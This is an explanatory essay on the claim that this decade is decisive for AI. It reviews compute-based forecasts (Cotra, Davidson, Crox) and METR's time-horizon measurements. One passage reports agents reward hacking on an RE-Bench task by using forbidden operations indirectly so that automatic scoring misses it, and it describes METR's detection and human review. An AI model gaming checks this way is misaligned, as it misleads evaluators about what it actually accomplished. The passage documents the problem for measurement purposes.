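# Task Horizons, Benchmark Trends and the Claim That This Decade Is Decisive

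## The claim that this era is decisive, and what evidence it needs

According to the decisive-decade claim, events of roughly the next ten years, chiefly in artificial intelligence (AI), will shape the long-run future far more than those of an ordinary decade. Supporters argue that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, may be close. They also think that choices about who controls it and what goals its makers give it could still matter centuries or even millions of years from now.

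People made versions of this claim before there was any good evidence about AI. Until about 2023, proponents based their dates mainly on theoretical estimates of the computing power that transformative AI would need. By 2026, they based them mainly on measured trends, especially the length of tasks AI can complete and how quickly new models saturate tests of reasoning. Measured trends are easier to check than theoretical estimates, but the claim involves much more than dates.

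### From the hinge of history to a single decade

The moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 he gave the idea its usual name: "We live during the hinge of history." He was concerned with whether humanity would survive the new powers that science had given it. If people used those powers wisely for a few centuries, their descendants could spread through the galaxy and would be much harder to wipe out. The astronomer Carl Sagan had already called this dangerous period the time of perils.

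Parfit asserted all this in print with little argument. The philosopher William MacAskill tried to set out the arguments for and against it in a forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), and a book chapter, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). The post distinguished two views that are often held together. Longtermism is the view that the value of an action depends mainly on its effects on the very long-run future. The hinge view is that the present is the most influential time ever. Neither implies the other, but MacAskill had the impression that many longtermists he knew would put the odds that this is the most influential century above 30%.

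In the chapter, MacAskill made the hinge view precise. He defined a time as influential to the extent that one can expect to do a lot of good by spending a unit of resources then rather than investing it for later. The hinge claim is then that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. MacAskill thought this unlikely, and one of his two arguments is arithmetic. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential, before looking at any evidence, is one in a hundred million. Raising that chance to one in ten takes evidence about ten million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A randomised trial that just passes the usual test of statistical significance provides a factor of about three. MacAskill wrote that supporters of the hinge view had "merely informal arguments", which were not based on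 data or, in general, on extrapolated trends.

His other argument is that knowledge keeps growing. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and would have made poor use of money meant to improve the distant future. People today may look just as confused to their descendants, in which case it would be better to leave the money for them to spend.

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Andreas Mogensen (2022) replied that MacAskill had addressed a different claim from Parfit's. MacAskill's version assumes that civilisation survives and spreads to the stars, so anyone who believed it would have no reason to worry about extinction this century. Parfit's hinge is a time when survival is in doubt. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, that possibility alone puts the starting odds of being among the million most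 influential people from now on at about 1 in 77,000. MacAskill's figure for a galaxy-wide future was one in a million trillion, about 13 trillion times smaller. Mogensen's correction looks right, but it does not make the claim likely. Raising the probability from 1 in 77,000 to one in ten still takes evidence that is more than 8,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

AI moved to the centre of the argument with Holden Karnofsky's "Most important century" series (2021), which he published on his blog Cold Takes while he was co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky saw a good chance that people would this century develop technologies, most likely advanced AI, after which humans as we know them would no longer be the main force in world events, and that whatever took their place would build highly stable civilisations across the galaxy, lasting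 billions of years. He put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Those figures rested mainly on biological anchors, a method that estimates the computing power AI will need by comparison with brains and evolution. He also discussed the problems with forecasting from trends in how impressive AI seems, which are relevant now that the case relies so heavily on trends.

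Later writers proposed a shorter decisive period. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) see a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within the coming decade, and argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in under ten years. They illustrate this speed by replaying the last century at ten times the pace. In that version, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, people walk on the moon in mid-1929, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Human thought and political institutions would not speed up with the technology, so people would face more hard decisions with less time for each. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, concludes in *Beyond the AI Hype* that if transformative effects could come within years, the policy decisions made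 now matter disproportionately.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level even sooner, within one to four years.

MacAskill doubted in 2020 that this is the most influential time in history, and in 2025 he co-wrote a case for urgency. These positions are compatible because a decade can matter far more than an ordinary one without being the most influential of all. This weaker claim is also much more probable before considering the evidence. His earlier objection still carries some weight, because if some later time within reach is more influential still, people who care about the long run have a reason to save their resources for it.

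### Three premises

The decisive-decade claim needs three things to be true.

1. Transformative AI arrives within the window (the arrival premise).
2. Its arrival has effects that last (the persistence premise).
3. What people do now changes those effects (the leverage premise).

The claim fails if any one of these conditions is not met. If transformative AI arrives in 2090, this decade is probably not the decisive one. If it arrives in 2030 but its effects fade within a century, it is a very big event but does not make the decade decisive. If the effects last but nobody can alter them, the decade is decisive only in the sense that an unstoppable asteroid would be. MacAskill's definition of influence includes this last requirement. Under his definition, if a hunter-gatherer could have shaped the whole human future but had no way of knowing that, they lived at a pivotal time but were not influential.

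Karnofsky separated the first two claims, giving different odds to "transformative AI this century" and "the most important century". Given transformative AI, he thought it at least 50% likely that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened, he thought it at least 50% likely that whatever replaced them could create a stable galaxy-wide civilisation. Multiplying these minimums by his two-thirds probability that transformative AI arrives this century gives one in six, near the bottom of the 15 to 30% he gave for the most important century in one sense or another. If new trend data made arrival certain, the same minimums would give only one in four, and the calculation would still leave out leverage.

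Even if AI changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, this era might not be the decisive one. Several more revolutions of that size might follow, and one of them might matter more. Karnofsky answered that AI could speed history up so much that many centuries' worth of events would happen in this one. That is possible, but no test of present-day AI can show that it will happen.

Trends in AI capabilities therefore bear directly only on the arrival premise, and they do not settle it. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often conflate: the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that developed it; its deployment in widely used products and workflows; and the start of measurable effects on productivity, labour markets or national security. Tests measure the first stage, but AI is by definition not transformative until it reaches the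 third. When US factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. Software spreads faster than wiring, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, so the old lag may be a poor guide. Still, the researchers whom Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 seemed to expect a long lag. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although some of that gap comes from the wording of the questions.

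The case for persistence rests on proposed mechanisms. A dictator today depends on supporters who can desert. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could instead rely on an automated army and bureaucracy, store a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI, and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. Two states could also bind themselves indefinitely to a treaty that AI systems enforce, even if both came to regret it. In *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"* (2021), Karnofsky described values "locked in" for billions of years. These mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has observed one working at anything like that scale, and Karnofsky listed lock-in among the weak points of his own series.

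On leverage, MacAskill and Moorhouse point to steps people could take today, such as spreading data centres across democratic countries or starting on a legal framework for property in space. They argue that some steps, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before the rapid change begins. But MacAskill observed in 2020 that long-term plans are harder to make when technology keeps changing, and Sarma and colleagues warn that if the shortest forecasts are correct, events may overtake much of the institutional preparation they describe. A steeper trend therefore makes early arrival more likely but may, past some point, reduce people's ability to influence the outcome.

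### Benchmarks, agents, computation and doubling

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. One well-known example, Massive Multitask Language Understanding, consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to medicine. The model GPT-3 scored about 44% on it in 2020. By 2024 several models scored above 86%, close to the roughly 90% that human experts score. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the top systems score so near the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. A saturated benchmark shows that systems have improved, but it can't measure how much they improve after that point.

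Answering exam questions is also unlike most work. An AI agent pursues a goal on its own over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment and looking at each result before choosing what to do next. To fix a faulty program, an agent might run it, read the error message, change a line and run it again. One bad early step can ruin everything after it, so researchers can learn something from the length of task an agent can finish that they can't learn from a score on short questions.

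Training computation is the total arithmetic that computers perform while a model learns from its data. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it has grown by a factor of around 4.5 a year since 2010 for notable leading models. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly ten thousand times as much as the company's earlier GPT-2. GPT-2 wrote grammatical text that meant very little, while GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about science and law. More computation explains only part of this improvement, because training methods also got better.

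Growth of this kind is exponential, meaning that the quantity doubles in a fixed period, called the doubling time. Suppose an agent can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. It reaches four hours after one year and 1,024 hours, about half a year of full-time work, after five years, or ten doublings. If the doubling time is twelve months instead, it reaches only 32 hours after five years, less than a working week. A small error in the doubling time can therefore make a forecast very wrong, and someone looking at one year of data could easily confuse the two cases.

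### What different kinds of evidence could show

Theoretical models could show roughly how much computation transformative AI would need, and so when somebody might be able to afford it. They were the main resource when AI systems could do too little to extrapolate from. Timed tests, in which people and AI systems attempt the same tasks, could show how long a task AI can now complete and how fast that length is growing. Reasoning benchmarks could show whether the gains extend to unfamiliar problems. Statistical re-analysis of the same results could show whether the trend holds under other reasonable ways of fitting it.

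Published arguments could show how writers get from a trend to the claim that this decade is decisive, and which steps have little evidence behind them. One such step is the argument that growth in AI's inputs (money, chips, electricity and researchers) must slow after about 2030, which would make the years before then the most likely time for a breakthrough. Forecasts turn a doubling time into a date, and could show how far the date moves when an assumption changes. Data on inputs could show whether the growth behind the trend can continue.

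Trials in real workplaces could show whether AI makes people faster at their jobs, and human graders could show whether people would accept work that passes an automatic check. Records from inside AI companies could show whether AI is already speeding up its own development. Sarma and colleagues consider this speedup the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. The companies can best track it, but competition gives each of them a reason to keep the data private.

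## Theoretical models: forecasting AI from computing power

Karnofsky's dates came mainly from the work of Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) forecast when a developer could first afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI model. Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Cotra estimated how many FLOP a transformative model would need and how many the richest developer could buy in each later year.

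Few documents have influenced when people expect transformative AI as much as Cotra's report. In a 2023 survey that Ahuja and Schmidt cite in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, respondents deferred to Cotra's report more than to anything except their own reasoning.

### What it might take to match a brain

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra could not directly measure how much computation it would take. She took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation had gone into making a brain. That question has several reasonable answers, and she used each as an anchor, which is why the method is called "biological anchors".

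Three of the anchors assume that a transformative model will do about as much arithmetic per second as a brain. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, set out the steps in a comment on Cotra's draft:

1. A brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, with plausible values from 10¹³ to 10¹⁶.
2. After comparing natural and engineered machines in several ways, Cotra raised this by a factor of ten for the AI of 2020, to 10¹⁶.
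3. A neural network running at that rate would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
4. Published results on language models suggested that training examples should grow roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. That implied about 10¹³ examples.
5. If each example takes H seconds of the model's experience, training costs 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ × H, or H × 10²⁹ FLOP. Cotra's own distributions centred on a figure about ten times higher, H × 10³⁰.

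Cotra called H the effective horizon length, and it was her largest source of uncertainty. *Grokking bioanchors* (2022), a guide to her report by the AI-trends research organisation Epoch AI, defines it roughly as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. That takes almost no time when a model is learning to predict the next word, but could take years of experience when it is learning to run a research programme. Cotra therefore allowed anything from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years) and split the range into three bands. The middle of the medium band is about 30,000 seconds, roughly a working day, and 30,000 × 10³⁰ gives the 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in the table below.

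| Anchor | What Cotra counted | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
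| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Every anchor is too low | – | 10% |

Each weight is the probability that the anchor is the working route that needs the least computing power. (The weights here are Shah's; Epoch AI swaps the figures for short and long horizons.) Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% because AI was already within reach of it in 2020 but had few major economic uses.

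The evolution anchor looks the strangest. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any one time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm. Ahuja and Schmidt started instead from the energy the Earth receives from the sun and got an upper bound of 2 × 10⁴⁰. That is a fifth of Cotra's figure, a small difference given that the anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion.

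Cotra's "horizon" was an assumption about how often a model needs feedback while it learns. Tests of AI agents now use "time horizon" for a measured result: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given probability. A model can have a short horizon in Cotra's sense and a long one in these tests, because a model trained largely on next-word prediction may still finish a job that takes a person hours.

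### When somebody could pay for it

Cotra spent far less time on the other side of the calculation, which combines three trends. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach about $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. She also expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

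A rough calculation for 2040 shows how these fit together. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. By 2040 the price has halved eight times, so a dollar buys 256 times as much. The budget has grown from $1 billion to about $180 billion, which buys 4.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If algorithms have also improved 256-fold, this is equivalent to about 1.2 × 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is enough for the short-horizon and genome anchors, but about 25 times too little for the medium-horizon one. Soon after 2040 spending reaches its ceiling and growth slows.

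Cotra's full model used wide probability distributions for the computation required and let each trend level off. Its median was 2052, with about an 8% chance of an affordable transformative model before 2030 and 78% before 2100. Shortages of data or new regulations could delay developers, but they might also find a cheaper route. Cotra guessed that these considerations roughly cancelled out, and rounded the median to 2050. She thought a reasonable person could put it anywhere from 2040 to 2080.

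Two years later, Cotra moved to the early end of that range. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she put the odds of transformative AI at 35% by 2036, up from about 15% in her 2020 estimate, and at 50% by 2040.

Her main reason was that she had set a lower threshold. She had been imagining AI that could do almost everything remote workers do, including scientific research, but by 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough. If building an AI scientist would take people ten years, and AI tools made them ten times faster, it would take one year. Such tools could speed up research without learning new skills as efficiently as people do, and her main argument for long training horizons had been that AI would need to learn efficiently.

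Some evidence pointed towards later dates. Hoffmann and colleagues had found that training data should grow in direct proportion to a model's size, which raised the estimated computing power needed to train a brain-sized network. About four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Cotra also wrote that she was surprised companies had not found more commercial uses for language models.

### Davidson's model: AI that helps to build AI

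In the 2020 model, AI does nothing to speed up AI research before the transformative system arrives. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, dropped that simplification. His central quantity is effective compute, the computation used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. If algorithms improve until one operation achieves what ten did in 2020, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 10²⁶. For the largest training run,

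effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

Davidson was more interested in how quickly AI would progress from partial to full automation of cognitive tasks than in when it would get there. His starting point was AI that could readily automate 20% of these tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and his endpoint was AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable and could make the necessary changes within a year. His best guess was that AI at the endpoint would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI at the starting point, though he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible.

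Without help from AI, effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, and the gap would take eight years to cross. When Davidson added bottlenecks in investment, the time rose to twelve years. He then let AI take over a growing share of chip and algorithm design, and the time fell to five years. When he ran the model with many combinations of the uncertain inputs, the median crossing took about three years. The crossing took less than ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than twelve years in another tenth.

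Davidson kept Cotra's estimates of the total requirement, but his median for full automation was 2043, compared with 2053 on his reading of her model. He gave three reasons for the difference: his model let developers spend more on the largest run, it assumed that AI would speed up its own development, and it recognized that a developer with a huge stock of chips could reach full automation sooner by running existing models at very large scale.

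The three years between AI with a massive effect on the economy and AI that can do all cognitive work may matter more to the decisive-decade claim than the date does. A government would have less than one US presidential term to use whatever leverage people have. But the three-year figure depends on the four-order-of-magnitude gap, and Davidson described the evidence for the gap's size as weak.

### Twelve orders of magnitude

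By 2026 both medians looked late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander credited Cotra with seeing that progress would come from ever larger training runs, and asked why her forecast was still about twenty years off. AI of the kind she described had not yet arrived, so her date was late only relative to newer forecasts. The growth rates behind it, however, can be checked against researchers' measurements.

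On Alexander's figures, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the measured figure was 3.0. The rest of the growth came from physical computation, where their forecast was much closer, at about 2.8-fold a year against a measured 3.6-fold.

Alexander puts the gap between the AI of 2020 and human-level AI at about twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant annual growth factor g, closing that gap takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(g) years. Correcting one input at a time shows where the error came from.

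| Inputs | Growth in physical computation | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 21.6 |
| Physical computation corrected | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 17.9 |
| Algorithms corrected | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.3× | 13.1 |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 11.7 |

Correcting algorithms alone removes 8.5 of the 9.9 excess years. Correcting physical computation alone removes 3.7.

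The table simplifies Cotra's model. At 3.6-fold a year from 2020, an increase of twelve orders of magnitude would take until around 2042, a decade before her median. But she assumed slower growth after 2025. From then on, her assumptions about spending, prices and algorithms multiply to roughly 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the same increase takes 30 years.

Cotra had warned readers about her estimate of algorithmic progress, the input that failed. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote in a passage that Alexander quotes. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained a series of image classifiers to match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012. By 2019, this took 44 times less computation, a halving about every 16 months, or a gain of about 1.7-fold each year. Cotra reasoned that researchers improve fastest on narrow problems with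 clear scores, so she expected slower progress towards a transformative model and lengthened the halving time to between two and three years.

That adjustment accounts for only about a third of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. Even the unadjusted figure was far too low. Alexander argues that this was because matching AlexNet had become an easy task, with few ways left to reduce the computing power it needed, while the most advanced models still had plenty of room for improvement.

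### Crox's recalculation

Alexander took his measured growth rates from a report card on Davidson's model by John Crox, who had used Epoch AI's data. Alexander wrote that the model gives a date of 2030 once it has the right numbers. Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) started from 2040, the date the model gives with Davidson's preferred settings. But the new growth rates alone moved that date only to late 2034. To get to about 2030, Crox also had to cut the effective compute that full automation requires from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³².

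Crox based the cut on what AI could already do. He judged that the systems of late 2024, trained with roughly 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson put six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% automation. Starting from 2.5% leaves a little over five, which puts full automation at 2 × 10³² effective FLOP. This change alone moves the date to 2032. Both changes together give late 2028 in Davidson's model, and Crox's three scenarios range from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

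Crox admitted that the 2.5% figure was hard to ground in data and worked with a range of 1 to 10%. He attributed about half of the total change to growth rates and called the other half more debatable. His growth rates also differ from Alexander's, at about 2.5-fold a year in the original model and 12-fold measured. On those numbers, algorithms explain a little over half of the error in growth, because physical computation also grew much faster than forecast. Algorithmic progress is still the largest single error, but correcting it alone doesn't produce a forecast of 2030.

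Algorithmic efficiency also can't be counted directly, as chips can. Crox noted that better algorithms might not act as a multiplier on computation at all, and that gains on one generation of models might not carry over to the next. A measured rate of 3.0 a year is still an estimate, though a much better one than a guess based on image classifiers.

### Were the anchors connected to anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected this approach entirely. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that the computation a brain uses, or that evolution used, has no known connection to the computation engineers will need, because they will build AI differently.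 He also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. In 1900 nobody could build an aeroplane and by 1920 people could, but adding up engine power would not have predicted the year. Separately, he thought Cotra's dates were too late.

Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out but defended the method as a way to set limits on the date. That defence holds up fairly well, but "probably this century" is much too loose a limit to support a claim about this decade.

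Moravec's record is also better than Yudkowsky's subtitle suggests. In 1999 he revised his date to 2040, and around 2000 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each used brain comparisons to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes this as a surprisingly good record, given what most people at the time would probably have said.

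Alexander judged Yudkowsky partly right. The new paradigm had not appeared, and progress had remained smooth and measurable. But Yudkowsky had also argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first, so the date would be earlier either way. Alexander thought this was basically correct, although the early progress came from existing methods.

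Some of Alexander's readers objected that the shift had already happened. From 2024, AI companies made large gains with test-time computation, the computation a model uses while it works on an answer, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning first. GPT-5 probably used no more than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had brought a hundredfold increase, so much of the progress came from something other than bigger training runs. These readers thought this was the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind.

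In his retrospective, Alexander had already granted that the 2024 change put a visible kink in the trend for task length, but he did not think it overturned the paradigm. He also thought it was probably too small to show up over twelve orders of magnitude. He seems right that it falls short of Yudkowsky's aeroplane, since reasoning models are still large neural networks trained in much the same way. The readers still have a point about measurement, because a model based only on training computation will miss gains from letting a system think for longer.

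Yudkowsky's complaint about the anchors themselves has held up better than Alexander allows. Alexander argued that the choice of anchor hardly mattered, because the high and low ones cancel out and the most plausible one sits near the average. But about half of Crox's revision came from replacing the biologically derived requirement with one nearly four orders of magnitude lower. At 3.6-fold growth a year, that difference amounts to more than six years.

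Alexander also considered the shortest anchor refuted, because AI can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds. This confuses the two meanings of "horizon". The short-horizon anchor is a claim about a training run of around 10³² FLOP, which nobody has yet done, even allowing for better algorithms.

According to Alexander's *Open Thread 422* (2026), a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph, found a related weakness in the second step of Cotra's calculation. Cotra had estimated how far AI lagged behind the brain partly from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020. This is a good objection because the step was meant to turn a fixed fact about brains into a requirement for that year's algorithms.

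### One or two inputs

The blogger nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's model, for all its detail, essentially depended on one assumption, that Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computation, would continue. If it does, someone will eventually be able to afford any amount of computation, even enough to rerun evolution. He added briefly that the forecast of algorithmic progress was also thinly researched.

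Alexander was not persuaded by nostalgebraist's objection about Moore's law. He wrote that every forecast has background assumptions, including that no meteor hits the Earth, and that the model is still useful if they are granted. Human-level AI also seemed likely to arrive before Moore's law ended. But he thought nostalgebraist had been right in spirit, because the result did depend on one or two inputs, and the input mentioned in passing turned out to matter most.

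Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, identified the technical fault a couple of years after the report. Cotra spread her uncertainty over the anchors but used fixed values for the rates of price decline and algorithmic progress. This made the forecast overconfident, with less than a 10% chance assigned to dates as early as many forecasters' current median estimates. If she had also used ranges for those two rates, a standard test of which inputs matter most would probably have exposed the problem in 2020.

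### Why these models lost their place

In 2021 Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* called biological anchors the best available method for estimating the date. The method's lasting weakness was that new AI systems provided almost no evidence about whether its threshold was right. Forecasters could check the growth rates, as Crox did, and the budgets. Cotra's $1 billion for the largest training run of 2025 was not far from the $400 million that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on training GPT-4.5, as cited in the discussion of Crox's update. But forecasters could test an anchor only once developers reached it, by seeing whether transformative AI followed. On Crox's figures, developers would have passed the lifetime anchor's 10²⁸ FLOP in about 2025, without transformative AI. The next anchor is 10,000 times larger and would take nearly four more years to reach even at twelvefold annual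 growth. A trend in AI capabilities, by contrast, gains a new data point whenever a company releases a better model.

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* measures progress in effective compute, as earlier models did, but it estimates the required amount by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete instead of deriving it from the brain. It treats the trend in task length as better evidence than any comparison with biology.

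## Timed-task tests: how a time horizon is measured

The time-horizon trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method. METR times people on a set of tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and estimates how each agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

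### The tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) supplied seven machine-learning research problems, each rated at eight hours.

Those two collections were useless for measuring early language models because GPT-3 failed every task in both. So METR wrote 66 one-step tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds. It drafted them all before running any AI on them, so that the writers couldn't favour questions that were easy or hard for a particular model.

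One of these short tasks is to choose which of four files, including "credentials.txt" and "main.py", is most likely to contain a password. A medium task, rated at 56 minutes, is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. A long one, rated at eight hours, is to speed up a tool for testing financial trades by a factor of 30, by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip without changing what the tool does.

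David Rein, who co-wrote the paper, explained its focus on software in an interview with Filan (2026), *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. METR worries most about AI that can do AI research or cyberattacks, and success in these fields is easy to check. AI companies also concentrate on them. Rein accepted that the companies' focus could make AI look better at other work than it is, but thought they might be able to apply the same training methods elsewhere.

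In January 2026, METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks. It also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat. The next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

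### Timing the people

METR hired contractors with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents, and METR paid bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. It also recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating. METR's own staff did the one-step tasks, using an app that timed them precisely. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

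The human time for a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which METR calculates by multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. Some people take several times as long as others, and the geometric mean stops one slow person from dominating the result. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates the time, as for 26 of the 31 longest tasks in the January 2026 suite.

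METR leaves out failed attempts because contractors often failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI. Some got bored or lacked the right expertise, and the pay scheme encouraged people to give up on a task early for one where they could earn more. But a failure can also mean that a task is hard, so ignoring failures probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are and AI look less capable than it is.

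In RE-Bench, by contrast, everyone gets eight hours and tries to score as high as possible. The average score of people who spent seven to nine hours is the pass mark for AI.

### Running and scoring the agents

METR turns a language model into an agent by connecting it to a scaffold, a program that runs the model's commands and shows it the results. Researchers choose the scaffold using a separate set of practice tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they run the agent six times on each real task, down from about eight in the original study. Another program scores each attempt. If a task is scored on a scale, METR counts the attempt as a success when it reaches the target set for people.

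Agents sometimes reach the target without properly doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. One RE-Bench task, for example, is to build a language model without using certain mathematical operations. Some agents used the forbidden operations indirectly, in ways an automatic check could not detect. METR now uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious attempts, and several human reviewers decide whether to change the score.

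Automatic scoring lets METR run about a thousand attempts for each new model, but it limits METR to tasks a program can check. AI companies can train models on the same kind of task through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the study's lead authors, wrote that this makes it hard to design automatically scored tests that don't overstate how well AI does real work.

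### From success rates to a horizon

METR now has a human time for every task and a success rate for every AI on it. In early 2025, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported, the best models almost always succeeded at tasks that took people less than four minutes, and succeeded less than 10% of the time at those that took more than about four hours. For each AI, METR fits a smooth curve through results like these:

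log-odds of success = a − b · log₂(human time)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. An even chance means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. When the human time doubles, log₂(human time) rises by one and the log-odds fall by b. b measures how sharply the AI's success drops as tasks get longer, while a sets the overall level. The fitting program finds the a and b that make the AI's actual successes and failures most probable.

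The curve crosses 50% where log₂(human time) = a/b, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power a/b. Kwa and colleagues write the same curve with the horizon as one of the two fitted parameters.

Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of two hours and b is 0.6. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. To raise the log-odds from 0 to 1.39, the human time must halve 1.39 ÷ 0.6 = 2.3 times. That makes it about five times shorter, so the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes. The same curve gives these predictions:

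| Human time | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 10 hours | 20% |

This slope is typical. In the original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The AI's success rate also falls gradually as tasks get longer, from four in five 24-minute tasks to one in five ten-hour tasks.

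The 80% horizon is calculated from the same two numbers as the 50% horizon, because they determine the whole curve. If a new model improves only on long tasks, the fitted curve may become flatter. With a 50% horizon of three hours and b of 0.4, the 80% horizon would be 16 minutes, even if the model had become no worse at short tasks. The formula also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found this to be untrue between two and 30 minutes.

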